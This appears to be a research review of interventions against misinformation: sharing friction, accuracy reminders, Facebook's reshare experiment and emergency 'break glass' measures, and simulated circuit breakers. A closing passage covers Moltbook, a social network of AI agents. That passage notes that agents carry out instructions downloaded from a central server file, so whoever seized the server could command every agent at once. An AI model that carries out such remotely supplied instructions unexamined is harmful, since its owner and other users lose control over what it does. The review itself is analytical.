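Even if the comment box did not make people think, the extra tap may still have put them off sharing. Henry, Zhuravskaya and Guriev (2022) found in *Checking and Sharing Alt-Facts* that each additional click substantially reduced sharing. In May 2019, during the European election campaign, they showed 2,537 French Facebook users two misleading claims by the far-right party Rassemblement National. The claims were that 87% of French laws come from European directives and that the EU wants to attract 50 million immigrants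 by 2050.

Participants who said they wanted to share the claims then had to click a Facebook share button and click again on a page showing how the post would look. Of the 302 people who said yes, 82 made the first click and 21 of those made the second. Almost three-quarters of the remaining people dropped out at each step.

That striking loss overstates the effect of a click. Henry and colleagues did not randomly assign some people to a shorter process, so there is no comparison group. Some participants may have said yes without meaning it. Others may have changed their minds because they saw the post as their friends would see it, not because of the effort of clicking.

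*Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth* (Guriev, Henry and colleagues, 2023) reports a better test, run during the 2022 US midterm elections. The researchers showed 3,501 American Twitter users four political tweets and asked whether they wanted to share one. Two were true (about student debt relief and about school bathrooms in Florida) and two were false (about tax inspectors and about a Supreme Court ban on condoms). In the control group, 28.0% chose a false tweet and 29.7% a true one.

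While deciding whether to share a tweet, a randomly chosen group learned that they would have to confirm their choice on an additional screen. This reduced the sharing of false tweets by 3.6 percentage points, or about 13%, and had no effect on the sharing of true ones. That reduction is significant only at the 10% level, so it could be due to chance.

However, Guriev and colleagues counted people's first answer, given before they reached the additional screen. The result therefore includes people put off by the prospect of another click, but not those who would have given up once they saw the screen. The full effect of a click is probably larger than 13%, though well below the three-quarters in the French study.

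The effect of a click also seems to depend heavily on where it comes in the process. In the control group of the American study, 57.7% of participants chose a tweet to share, 13.9% went on to click the button that resembled Twitter's, and 11.3% finished. Most of those who dropped out did so before clicking that button, and only about a fifth of those who clicked it dropped out afterwards. People who have already shown that they mean to share are apparently much harder to stop.

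### Four prompts in one experiment

Guriev and colleagues tested three other prompts in the same experiment. One group saw a warning to think carefully and a reminder that a lot of false news was circulating. Another could read fact-checks of the two false tweets. The last group had to rate the accuracy and political slant of all four tweets before deciding. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

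| Prompt | Sharing a false tweet | Sharing a true tweet | False tweets as a share of all sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28.0% | 29.7% | 49% |
| Extra click | −3.6 points | No clear change | 45% |
| Warning about false news | −11.5 points | +8.1 points | 30% |
| Offer of a fact-check | −13.6 points | −7.8 points | 40% |
| Request to assess the tweets | −14.1 points | No clear change | 33% |

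The warning, the fact-checks and the request to assess the tweets reduced false sharing by similar amounts, with no statistically significant differences between them. Their effects on true tweets differed much more. Offering fact-checks reduced the sharing of true tweets by about a quarter, while the warning increased it by about as much. The warning had little effect on total sharing, so it is the easiest of the three for a company that depends on activity to accept.

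The increase in true sharing probably wouldn't be as large on a real platform. Participants could share only one of the four tweets, so someone who decided against a false tweet had a reason to pick a true one instead. Twitter has no such limit. The result for true tweets also depends heavily on one tweet, about student debt, which accounted for more than three-quarters of true sharing in the control group.

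The experiment probably overstates how much fact-checks reduce the sharing of true tweets. Everyone in that group had to get past the offer of a fact-check, even if they only wanted to share a true tweet, whereas a platform would normally attach a fact-check only to the false post. Any prompt that appears only on suspect content avoids interrupting everyone else. Twitter tested this kind of prompt in a randomised trial that asked users to review replies that seemed to contain harmful language. Jahn and colleagues describe the results as promising.

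### Separating effort from reflection

A prompt can reduce sharing in two ways. It can make sharing more of a nuisance, which should discourage true and false posts alike. Or it can make people think about whether a post is true and how they will look if it isn't, which should discourage mostly the posts they already doubt. The second effect is much more useful against misinformation, but it would work on an AI agent only if accuracy affected what the agent chose to post.

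Guriev and colleagues built a model to estimate how much each of these contributed. They also included a third possibility, that a prompt changes people's beliefs about whether a tweet is true. In the model, the value V that a person gets from sharing a tweet is

V = a + α₁ν + α₂π + α₃νπ

where ν is the probability the person gives to the tweet being true, π measures how well it fits the person's politics, and a is the general appeal of the tweet. The model then splits the choice in two. Leaving out some scaling constants, the chance that a person who shares something picks tweet j is

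P(j | share) = e^(Vⱼ) / (e^(V₁) + e^(V₂) + e^(V₃) + e^(V₄))

and the chance of sharing anything at all is

P(share) = 1 / (1 + e^(C − I))

where I is the logarithm of the sum in the first formula (a measure of how attractive the four tweets are together) and C is the cost of sharing.

Each explanation corresponds to a different part of the model. Changes in belief appear in ν, which the researchers measured by asking participants to rate the tweets and paying them for accuracy. The warning reduced the average rating of false tweets by 5.3 percentage points, from 38.9%, and the offer of fact-checks reduced it by 6.2 points.

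The effect of reflection appears in α₁, the weight people put on truth when choosing between tweets. It was 1.04 in the control group and 2.14 in the group that saw the warning. Suppose two tweets have the same general appeal and are politically neutral, and a person is certain that one is true and the other is false. With no prompt, someone who shares is 2.8 times as likely to pick the true tweet as the false one (e^1.04). After the warning, this rises to 8.5 times.

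The effect of effort appears in C, the fall in sharing that remains after allowing for how attractive people found the tweets. C was 19.8 percentage points for the offer of fact-checks and 14.7 for the request to assess the tweets, but only 2.6 for both the extra click and the warning, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

To turn these estimates into shares of the total effect, Guriev and colleagues simulated the experiment with some explanations switched off. They then averaged each explanation's contribution over the different orders in which the explanations could be switched back on (a method called Shapley decomposition). The table gives the results in percentage points.

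| Prompt | False: belief | False: reflection | False: effort | True: belief | True: reflection | True: effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra click | 0.0 | −0.9 | −2.9 | −0.4 | +4.1 | −3.7 |
| Warning | −1.2 | −7.6 | −2.7 | +0.7 | +11.3 | −4.4 |
| Fact-check offer | −1.2 | −1.8 | −10.5 | +0.6 | +6.0 | −14.6 |
| Request to assess | −0.7 | −5.6 | −7.5 | +0.1 | +7.9 | −10.6 |

Changes in belief explained little of these effects, even for fact-checks. About two-thirds of the warning's effect on false tweets came from reflection, while more than three-quarters of the effect of offering fact-checks came from effort. The extra click seemed not to affect sharing of true tweets, but in the model this is because two opposite effects cancelled out.

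The French study provides some independent support for the finding on beliefs. When Henry and colleagues made fact-checks optional, only 39% of participants chose to read one, yet sharing fell by about 45%, as much as when everyone had to see them. Knowing that a fact-check existed seems to have been enough to reduce sharing, since people who declined to read one shared 60% less than the researchers had predicted from their characteristics, compared with 39% less for those who did read one.

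Guriev and colleagues interpret the model's α₁ as concern for reputation, on the theory that well-informed followers will think less of someone who shares a false story. The experiment can't separate this motive from a dislike of spreading falsehoods, because both would lead to the same choices. The cost term is a residual that includes the time a prompt takes, boredom, fatigue and anything else that makes people less willing to share, regardless of content. The figures for the extra click are especially uncertain because its total effect was so small.

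Some of the model's predictions are also implausibly large. The researchers estimate that raising the proportion of well-informed users from 4% to 6% would reduce false sharing by 6.6 percentage points and increase true sharing by 13.1, nearly all because people would expect their audience to notice mistakes. The direction makes sense, since reputation matters only if someone can spot a falsehood, but it's hard to believe that so few extra people would make so much difference.

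The response to Twitter's comment box fits added effort much better than it fits reflection. Sharing fell, but no more for unreliable outlets than for others, and users mostly typed only a word or two to get past the box. Jahn and colleagues' simulation produced the same result for friction with no teaching component.

Asking directly about accuracy seems to work better. In *Exploring Lightweight Interventions at Posting Time to Reduce the Sharing of Misinformation*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhang and colleagues (2021) asked 1,668 people whether they would share news headlines. Some first had to say whether the headline was accurate, and some also had to give a reason. Both requests reduced the sharing of true and false headlines, but reduced false ones more. The proportion of shared headlines that were true rose further when people had to write a reason as well as judge accuracy. Also having them work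 through a checklist of possible reasons brought no additional benefit.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues point out that even small improvements in the mix of true and false posts people share can add up as posts are reshared. If people share a fraction f of the false posts they see and a fraction t of the true ones, each round of sharing multiplies the ratio of false to true posts by f/t. In Guriev and colleagues' experiment, f/t was 0.94 in the control group and 0.44 with the warning. Starting from equal numbers of true and false posts, after three rounds of sharing 46% of posts would be false without the warning and 8% with it. This optimistically assumes that the warning works equally well each time.

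Another approach is to let users accept financial responsibility for the truth of what they share. Nichols (2025, *Truth Warrants*) tested such a feature in three large studies and found that it improved the quality of the news people shared. It doesn't slow down people who decline to use it, though a well-funded propagandist could presumably afford to lose the money.

### Accuracy reminders on Facebook and Twitter

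The warning in Guriev and colleagues' experiment is an accuracy reminder, an approach that the psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand have promoted. The idea is that most people would rather share accurate news but get distracted on social media, so a reminder should help. Guriev and colleagues cite an overview of twenty experiments in which reminders always shifted the balance of sharing towards true news. In about half of the experiments, people also shared more true news, though the size of the increase was often uncertain.

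Survey experiments typically find that reminders reduce people's willingness to share false claims by 9% to 10%. This is much less than the 41% fall that Guriev and colleagues found with their warning. Their effect may be larger partly because participants chose one of four tweets right after reading the warning.

Critics have doubted that these results would carry over to real platforms. Some argue that reminders do not work on Republicans, and others that they fail when a post touches on values central to someone's political identity. A more basic problem is that a reminder can only stop people from sharing claims they already suspect are false, and much of the misinformation circulating may be more believable than the examples in surveys.

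Lin, Garro and colleagues (2024) addressed these doubts in *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*, which reports two very large trials of reminders delivered as advertisements. A research team at Meta ran the first on about 33 million US Facebook users in early 2023. The reminders included tips for thinking critically, a nine-second video and a message that 88% of Americans consider it important for online news to be accurate. Users in the treatment group received an average of 3.2 reminders over three weeks, while a control group saw ordinary advertisements.

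Among the 6.5% of participants who had shared misinformation in the week before the trial, the reminder reduced the chance of sharing any in the following hour by 2.6% (95% confidence interval about 0.8% to 4.4%). It had no detectable effect on the other participants. The reminder did not significantly reduce how many other posts people shared, which suggests that it worked by making them reflect. Over the full three weeks, Lin and colleagues detected no effect even among people who had shared misinformation before the trial.

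Academic researchers ran the Twitter trials in 2021 and 2022, with far more frequent reminders. They targeted 75,763 active users who had recently shared content from low-quality sites, tweets about a "deep state" or hashtags from a Canadian anti-vaccination protest. Users in the treatment group were due to see about three reminders a day for at least eight days, drawn from 50 videos so that people would not learn to ignore them. Sharing of low-quality content fell by 3.7% across the whole treatment group. Only about 60% of the group saw a reminder, and the researchers estimate a fall of 6.3% for those who did.

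These effects are real, but the Twitter results are less solid than the headline figures suggest. A fourth experiment, on 81,290 less active users, found no effect, and neither did an analysis combining all four experiments. Lin and colleagues argue that this is to be expected, since a reminder can't stop people from sharing misinformation they weren't going to share. The number of low-quality tweets fell, but the reminders had no significant effect on the fraction of users' tweets that were low-quality.

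The trials only partly answer the critics. They show that some people share misinformation carelessly and will share less of it after a reminder. But the effects are small enough that most of the sharing could still come from people who believe what they post or don't care whether it is true. On Twitter, the reminder's effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, but the estimate was so imprecise that the gap could be as large as the average effect. This result is therefore weak evidence against the claim that reminders fail with Republicans, and it does not conflict with Ershov and Morales's finding that conservatives responded less to the comment box.

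Lin and colleagues give several reasons why the effects were smaller than in surveys. Many people scroll past advertisements without looking at them, and software that classifies posts as misinformation makes mistakes, which shrinks the measured difference between the groups. Users in the control group may also have seen less misinformation because people in the treatment group were sharing less of it. Timing probably matters too, since an advertisement appears at an arbitrary moment, whereas a prompt on the share button appears when someone is deciding whether to share.

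Even a small effect could be worthwhile if it applied to every share. For a false story with an R of 0.9, a 2.6% cut would lower R to 0.877 and reduce the expected cascade from 10 shares to about 8. But that reduction would require everyone about to share the story to have just seen a reminder, and people might soon stop noticing a message that appeared so often. Lin and colleagues found that reminders on Twitter worked as well at the end of their campaigns as at the beginning, but the longest campaign lasted 22 days, which is too short to show how people would react to a permanent prompt.

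## Caps on viral reach: Facebook feeds without reshares and pauses on fast-spreading posts

A sharing prompt leaves the decision to the user, but a platform that ranks posts can also limit how many people see a shared post, whatever users decide. In 2020 Facebook did this by letting researchers remove every reshared post from some volunteers' feeds, and by making a series of emergency changes for all users around the presidential election. The experiment is much better documented, but the emergency changes are closer to the proposed circuit breakers.

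### Three months without reshares

Reshares make up more than a quarter of the posts in Facebook users' feeds, according to *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), a summary by IDDP, a research institute at George Washington University. These posts come from strangers, and users see them only because a friend, group or page they are connected to has shared them. To test the effect of reshares, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in a paper of the same title, removed them from the feeds of a random set of US users for three months around the 2020 election.

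The study was part of a partnership between Meta and outside academics. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) explains that Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and that the lead academics had the final say over the text. The partnership's independent observer, Michael Wagner, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

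*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) gives the fullest summary of the method. Facebook invited 14.6 million adult users in the US, and 193,880 (1.3%) agreed to answer five surveys and share their Facebook activity. Only about 23,000 people were in the reshare experiment, so the partnership presumably divided the volunteers among several studies. The control group kept its ordinary feed. The treatment group saw no reshares from friends, groups or pages (the public profiles of publications, companies and politicians), but still saw their original posts. To make the results more representative of US users, the researchers weighted them by traits such as predicted ideology, number of friends and days active.

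| | Ordinary feed | Feed without reshares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content from sources that share the user's politics | 53.7% | 51.1% |
| Content from sources on the other side | 20.7% | 19.7% |
| Content from politically moderate sources | 22.6% | 26.2% |
| Daily time on Facebook, compared with the average US user | +73% | +64% |

The three differences in content are all statistically significant (p < 0.005), though none is large. The last row implies that people without reshares spent about 5% less time on Facebook. They did not move to other social networks in significant numbers. The proportion of posts from friends in their feed fell by 10 percentage points, and posts from groups and pages replaced them.

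The treatment group also saw much less political news, clicked and reacted less, and clicked on fewer partisan news stories. Exposure to untrustworthy sources fell too, but accounts of the study differ on how much. R Street Institute's *How Much Do Re-shares on Social Media Change Beliefs or Opinions?* quotes a fall of nearly a third in the share of content from these sources, while Iyer gives a fall from 6.2% to 2.5%, or 60%. The first figure is probably right, and the 6.2% may belong to a different category of content.

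People whose feeds had no reshares knew less about the news. The effect was clear among the participants, but less certain after the researchers weighted the results to represent all users. Andrew Guess, the lead author, told Princeton SPIA that more reshared content comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones, so on balance reshares inform people. This counts against capping all sharing equally, because the cap would remove more good information than bad.

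The researchers found no significant change in political polarisation, belief in various factual claims, trust in the media, acceptance of the election as legitimate or support for political violence.

### What the null result can bear

A result that is not statistically significant does not rule out an effect too small for the study to detect. A sister experiment suggests how large such an effect might be. Its researchers paid Facebook users $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election. The users' dislike of the other party, relative to their own, fell by 0.031 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.062 to almost exactly zero. The effect was not significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. Even a fall of 0.062 would move someone in the middle of the population by only two or three percentile places. If leaving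 Facebook for six weeks does so little, it would be surprising if removing reshares for three months did much more.

Two other experiments from the partnership reduced particular kinds of content. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that cutting content from politically like-minded sources by about a third had no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including belief in false claims. Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, cut what people saw from sources that repeatedly publish misinformation by about 70% and again found no measurable effects, even among people who had seen a lot of such content before the experiment. That weakens the objection that most participants saw too little misinformation for its removal to matter.

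Together, these experiments are fairly strong evidence that changing one person's feed for a few months hardly alters that person's politics. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of a cap that applies to everyone. The reshare experiment involved about 23,000 people on a network with more than 200 million adult users in the US, so it removed only a few recipients from each cascade and left R in the branching model almost unchanged. Participants' friends still saw viral posts and could talk about them. Publishers had no reason to change what they posted, whereas a ban on resharing for everyone would sharply reduce the reward for writing something that people pass on.

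The study lasted three months, which may be too short to change attitudes that have built up over many years. It also ran during a presidential election, when people's minds are hard to change. The participants used Facebook much more than the average user, and weighting can correct only for traits that the researchers measured.

The experiment also measured average effects, while some harms are rare and extreme. The killings that led WhatsApp to limit forwarding did not require a change in the average Indian user's opinions. A survey of 23,000 people could easily miss an effect on the few who might act on a rumour.

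### Facebook changed its algorithm during the experiments

Facebook made emergency changes to its feed, which it called "break glass" measures, while the experiments were running. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) counts 63 of them. It criticizes a sister study, also led by Guess, which ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020 and compared Facebook's ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first. That study had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed, which made Facebook's algorithm look protective.

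Using a separate Meta dataset on views of news links, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% after election day and stayed lower until early March. They argue that the emergency changes probably caused this fall and so explain a considerable part of the ranked feed's advantage. If the changes had reduced untrustworthy content by 24% throughout the experiment, and only in the ranked feed, the advantage without them would have been about 22%. Allowing for the fall coming almost halfway through gives about 32%. These figures are rough because the two studies define untrustworthy content differently and Bagchi and colleagues cannot rule out other causes by comparing periods. The algorithm probably did reduce such content in normal times, but by less than the experiment reported.

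Science, which had published the original study, printed the criticism with an editorial saying that Meta's emergency measures may have swayed the conclusions, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Guess and his co-authors had acknowledged in the original paper that a different ranking system might have given different results, but their critics replied that this did not cover a control group whose feed changed partway through the study. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* extends the complaint to the whole partnership, noting that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

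The criticism is less serious for the reshare experiment, because both groups were on Facebook at the same time and the random comparison between them is still fair. However, if the emergency changes had already pushed untrustworthy posts down everyone's feed, removing reshares took away fewer of those posts than it would have in an ordinary year, which could have made the effect on beliefs smaller. The same limitation applies to Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues' experiment.

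### What would set off a circuit breaker

One of Facebook's emergency measures was a "virality circuit breaker". A breaker could trip based on how fast a post is spreading or how many shares or views it has. Instead of only pausing recommendations, a platform could switch off the share button or hide the post, either until someone has reviewed it or for a fixed time.

Few platforms are known to have used a circuit breaker that pauses fast-spreading posts for review. WhatsApp's one-chat rule comes close, since it takes effect after five forwards, but it involves no review and never ends. In 2020, Twitter stopped recommending tweets from accounts a user did not follow, but this applied to all such tweets regardless of how fast they were spreading. Facebook called its own measure a circuit breaker but has published very little about how it worked.

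Pausing posts at a lower number of reshares covers more of what people see but leaves more posts to review. In *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) studied every post by US adults that at least one person reshared between 1 July 2020 and 1 February 2021, about a billion posts in all. Only 1.2% of these reached 100 reshares, but that is 12.1 million posts, or about 56,000 a day. A company that sent each of them to a human reviewer would need a very large staff for the US alone. A pause triggered at 100 reshares would also miss the posts that never reached that number, which accounted for 45.5% of all views.

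A higher trigger, such as a million views, would make the work manageable. About 1.6% of the posts with 100 or more reshares, or roughly 900 a day, reached that level. But each post would already have been seen a million times before it was paused. Any trigger based on the size of a single cascade can also be evaded by someone who posts the same thing many times and keeps every copy below the threshold.

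### Facebook's emergency measures in 2020

González-Bailón and colleagues used public sources to date the emergency measures and identified two periods when Facebook intervened most heavily. The academics on the team asked Meta for more details but did not get them, so the dates are approximate. The table shows the average number of reshares for posts that were reshared at least 100 times. "Misinformation" means posts that Facebook's outside fact-checkers had rated false.

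| Period | Emergency measures | Misinformation | Political posts | All posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July to 8 October 2020 | Few | 770 | 735 | 951 |
| 9 October to 10 December | Many | 495 | 674 | 928 |
| 10 to 31 December | Few | 572 | 583 | 885 |
| January 2021 | Many | 534 | 645 | 798 |

When Facebook introduced the first set of measures, the average misinformation cascade shrank by 36%, compared with 8% for political posts and 2% for all posts. It grew again when Facebook relaxed the measures and shrank slightly when they returned. This pattern is consistent with the measures working and affecting misinformation most, but the later changes were small, and the average political cascade changed in the opposite direction both times.

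The number of large misinformation cascades fell even more, by about 90% between July and the start of December. Views of them dropped to nearly zero in the two weeks before the election. But the decline began in July, three months before the first period of heavy intervention. González-Bailón and colleagues doubt that Americans were losing interest in politics before such a contested election, and suspect that Facebook made other, undisclosed changes. The count also depends on how many posts fact-checkers checked. If they fell behind in the autumn, some misinformation would have gone unlabeled and uncounted.

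Other evidence on the emergency measures is mixed. Bagchi and colleagues estimate that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by 24%, which also suggests the measures had an effect. But González-Bailón and colleagues cite an earlier study that found minimal effects from one measure meant to promote credible sources after the election. Because the 63 changes overlapped in time, nobody outside Meta can say what the circuit breaker contributed.

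Ershov and Morales's 2021 working paper, an early version of their study of Twitter's comment box, also covers Facebook's decision to reduce the visibility of content in its feed. News sharing fell significantly on both platforms, but on Facebook it fell relatively more for outlets with a poor record on facts, the reverse of the pattern on Twitter. This is probably because Facebook could choose which content to show less, while Twitter's box appeared on every retweet. Unlike uniform friction, visibility limits can be selective, but the company then has to decide which sources deserve less reach.

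Under Facebook's permanent rules at the time, a page lost visibility after two "strikes" for misinformation within 90 days, and a group did after three. Ordinary users faced no penalty until May 2021, according to Northeastern University. Users started 89% of the large cascades that fact-checkers rated false, although pages started more large cascades overall. González-Bailón and colleagues think the penalties deterred pages and left a gap that users filled.

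These users were already under a reach cap, because Facebook limits each person to 5,000 friends, whereas a page can have tens of millions of followers. Misinformation still reached millions of people, but the cap seems to have changed how it spread. Compared with other posts that received the same number of reshares, misinformation travelled more slowly and through longer chains, with fewer reshares at each step. Less than 1% of users were responsible for most of the false content.

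Facebook withdrew many of the emergency measures in late November and December 2020. Some employees have said it did this to protect growth, according to a book that Bagchi and colleagues cite. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) describes a later, blunter approach, in which the company repeatedly changed its algorithm to make news and "civic" content about elections and social issues less visible. Critics worried that this would leave people less informed and easier to mislead, which fits the fall in news knowledge among people who saw no reshares.

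### Simulating breakers, bans and nudges

No one can separate the effects of Facebook's measures, so the best estimates of what a circuit breaker might do come from simulations. Bak-Coleman and colleagues based one on election rumours on Twitter. They searched 1.04 billion tweets for 430 misleading stories that analysts had identified while monitoring the election, found 544 bursts of activity, and kept those that their model could reproduce.

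The model moves in steps of five minutes. The expected number of posts in each step depends on a hidden quantity v, the story's current virality:

expected posts at step t = e^(α + βv), using v from step t − 1

v at step t = δe^(−λt) × (v at step t − 1) + x

Here x is the logarithm of the total follower count of everyone who posted in the previous step, and α, β, δ and λ are fitted separately to each burst. Posts by accounts with many followers push v up, and the δe^(−λt) term makes v fade as people lose interest or run out of others to tell.

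Each measure changes a different part of this model. The ranges in the table are 89% credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals.

| Measure | Change to the model | Fall in total posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove every post about a story after four hours | Posts set to zero | 55.6% (50.7 to 59.2) |
| Circuit breaker after four hours | v cut by 10% at every step | 45.3% (39.4 to 49.8) |
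| Nudge that reduces sharing by 10% | Every poster's follower count cut by 10% | 26.4% (18.1 to 33.5) |
| Ban verified accounts after three misleading stories | Accounts deleted after the third story | 12.7% (2.3 to 23) |
| Modest combination | See below | 53.3% (48.2 to 58.2) |
| Stronger combination | See below | 63.0% (58.4 to 66.9) |

The breaker and the nudge both involve a "10%" cut, but the breaker's is much larger. The breaker cuts x by 10%, and because x is a logarithm, this reduces an audience of one million to about 250,000. The nudge reduces the same audience to 900,000. A breaker that hides a story from three-quarters of its potential audience is severe, so the 45.3% figure does not show that a gentle one would be enough.

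The estimates for both the breaker and outright removal also assume that the platform catches every misleading story. If it caught only one in five, removal after four hours would reduce total posts by about 11%, assuming the stories it caught were typical. Users can get around such measures by posting screenshots or links to other sites.

The three-strikes rule counts sharing a misleading story as well as writing one. Otherwise, the owner of a large account could use it to promote disposable small accounts and never receive a strike. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also tested keeping out 1,504 accounts that had disappeared from Twitter by late January 2021, many presumably after the attack on the Capitol. They report a fall of 30%, which lies outside their interval of 10.2% to 22.7%, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

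The modest combination is meant to be realistic for a platform. A breaker reduces virality by 10% for 5% of content after two hours, and the platform removes a fifth of that content after four hours. A nudge reduces everyone's sharing by 10%. Banned accounts stay banned, and the three-strikes rule applies to verified accounts and accounts with more than 100,000 followers. The stronger combination doubles the size of the nudge and the breaker, applies the breaker to twice as much content, halves the response times and lowers the follower threshold to 50,000.

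Bak-Coleman and colleagues conclude that combining measures works much better than relying on any one of them. This is true, but the breaker contributes very little. It applies to only 5% of content, so it can hardly reduce the total by more than 5%, and probably reduces it by half that. The measures also don't seem to strengthen each other. If the nudge, the existing bans and the rule for verified accounts each removed their usual share of what the others left, the total reduction would be between 46% and 55%, depending on which figure for the existing bans is right. The simulated result lies within that range. The stronger combination reduces the total by less than ten additional percentage points, for roughly twice the effort.

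These results come from simulations of one platform during one election, and no one has tested the limits on a real network. Twitter already had some measures of its own in place, so the results show what additional limits might achieve.

### Who sees a false story first

A pause on a fast-spreading post has to take effect before most of the damage is done. *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform* (Tokita, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much time that leaves. The study followed 139 popular news articles from mainstream and fringe sources on Twitter between November 2019 and February 2020. Six professional fact-checkers rated each article and found 37 of them false or misleading.

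The researchers wanted to count the people who were likely to believe an article, not just those who saw it. They surveyed about 90 Americans on each article within 48 hours of its publication to estimate how belief varied with political ideology. They then estimated the ideology of the Twitter users who might have seen it. If 1,000 conservatives and 1,000 liberals saw an article that 40% of conservatives and 10% of liberals believed, it would have reached 500 "receptive" users.

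The average false article reached half of its receptive audience, the people likely to believe it, within three hours and 60.8% within six. Receptive people also tended to see it earlier. They made up 42.8% of the people who saw a false article in the first hour, compared with 37.7% a day later. A measure applied late therefore protects fewer people, and a smaller share of them are likely to believe the article.

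Tokita and colleagues simulated four measures on the false articles. The results below assume that the platform acts immediately.

| Measure | Assumed effect | Fall in receptive users reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friction on retweeting | Retweets 75% less likely | 16.5% |
| Fact-check label | Retweets 25% less likely, belief 17% less likely | 22.4% |
| Light reduction in visibility | Tweets 25% less likely to appear in feeds | 21.7% |
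| Heavy reduction in visibility | Tweets 75% less likely to appear in feeds | 68.2% |

Reducing visibility by 75% shrank the receptive audience about four times as much as reducing retweets by 75%. Accounts with many followers often introduced these articles, and their followers saw the original tweet whether or not anyone retweeted it. The label's result comes mostly from the assumption that it makes people less likely to believe the article. Without that assumption, the label would have reduced the receptive audience by only about 6%, through its effect on retweets. Twitter reported that its comment box reduced sharing by only 20%, and scaling the result for a 75% cut in retweets down to that level gives a reduction of roughly 4%.

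This seems to contradict Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who found that a 10% nudge reduced posts by 26.4%. The results differ partly because Bak-Coleman and colleagues modeled a nudge by shrinking the audience of everyone who posted, including those who wrote original tweets. In practice, that reduces visibility, so their result is better evidence about demoting posts than about persuading people not to share them. They also counted posts, while Tokita and colleagues counted people reached.

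Tokita and colleagues assumed that everyone who follows an account eventually sees its tweets. This assumption exaggerates the total audience, and it may exaggerate the importance of large accounts if ranking hides many of their tweets, but it is unlikely to reverse the comparison.

The benefit of reducing visibility shrinks quickly with delay. The heavy version still reduces the receptive audience by 60% or more if the platform acts within an hour, but by 25% or less after ten hours. Facebook may have more time to act, because about two-thirds of its large cascades kept growing for at least a week, although they grew fastest in the first 24 hours.

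Fact-checkers can rarely finish within an hour, so a breaker would usually have to pause a post before anyone knew whether it was true. If it reacted only to speed or audience size, it would mostly stop true stories. In Tokita and colleagues' sample, the average true article reached about 4.8 million potential viewers and the average false one about 450,000, and the true ones reached half of their receptive audience at least as fast. González-Bailón and colleagues found that misinformation spread relatively slowly on Facebook, which suggests the same problem there. A breaker could also use other signals, such as a source's record or an automated guess at whether a claim is false, but it would then depend on how good those judgements were as much as on how fast it paused posts.

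## Moltbook: posting limits on a social network of AI agents

In early 2026 the website Moltbook began applying limits like these to AI agents instead of people. It opened in late January as a version of the discussion site Reddit for agents, which post in topic forums called submolts, comment on one another's posts and vote. People are only supposed to watch. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) reports over a million registrations in the first week, though most of those accounts never did anything visible. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) had counted about 185,000 active agents by October.

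Moltbook's operators changed the agents' instructions at least six times in the first six weeks. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, measured what happened after each change, using 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 40 days. They concluded that hard constraints change agents' behaviour immediately, while agents mostly ignore soft guidance. Their figures support this conclusion much less well than they suggest, so the study is weaker evidence for capping AI agents than it first appears.

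### How an agent uses the site

Moltbook's agents typically run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that stays on in the background on the owner's computer and connects a language model to messaging apps and other tools. The owner installs Moltbook as a "skill", a text file of instructions. Following these instructions, the agent adds a step to its "heartbeat", a list of tasks that OpenClaw runs on a timer. In this step, the agent downloads a second file from Moltbook's server and carries out whatever instructions it contains, such as checking the feed, commenting on a post or writing a new one. Moltbook later added a third file, which lists limits on what agents may do.

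The operators can therefore change the behaviour of thousands of agents by editing one file, without having to persuade anyone. This is also a serious risk, because anyone who took over the server could send harmful instructions to every agent that checked in, without any agent having to share them.

However, an account can post without downloading these files, because Moltbook accepts posts from any program that has the account's access key, including a simple script that doesn't use a language model. A rule must be in the server's software to affect everything that posts, because a rule in the instruction file affects only agents that read the file.

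### Six changes in six weeks

Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered 41 old copies of the three files from the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, and found six changes to study. They compared the seven days before each change with the seven days after, except for the last change, where they had only four days afterwards.

| Date (2026) | Change | Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
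| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | Timing of comments | No visible effect | |
| 5 February | Check-ins every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Posts that received a comment | 90.1% | 32.0% |
| 8 February | Caps on an agent's first day: 3 posts, 20 comments, 1 new community | First-day actions per new agent | 32.91 | 3.96 |
| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the main forum | Crypto posts there per day | 24,055 | 4,167 |
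| 25 February | Puzzle before a post becomes visible; looser rules on following other agents | Posts per day | 12,176 | 31,629 |
| About 1 March | New check-in routine that discourages needless posts | Posts per day | 33,868 | 17,616 |

None of these comparisons has a control group. The first four changes came within 15 days, so the week after one change often includes the next change. The site was also brand new, and it went offline for 44 hours at the start of February after a security breach.

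### The comment limit and faster check-ins

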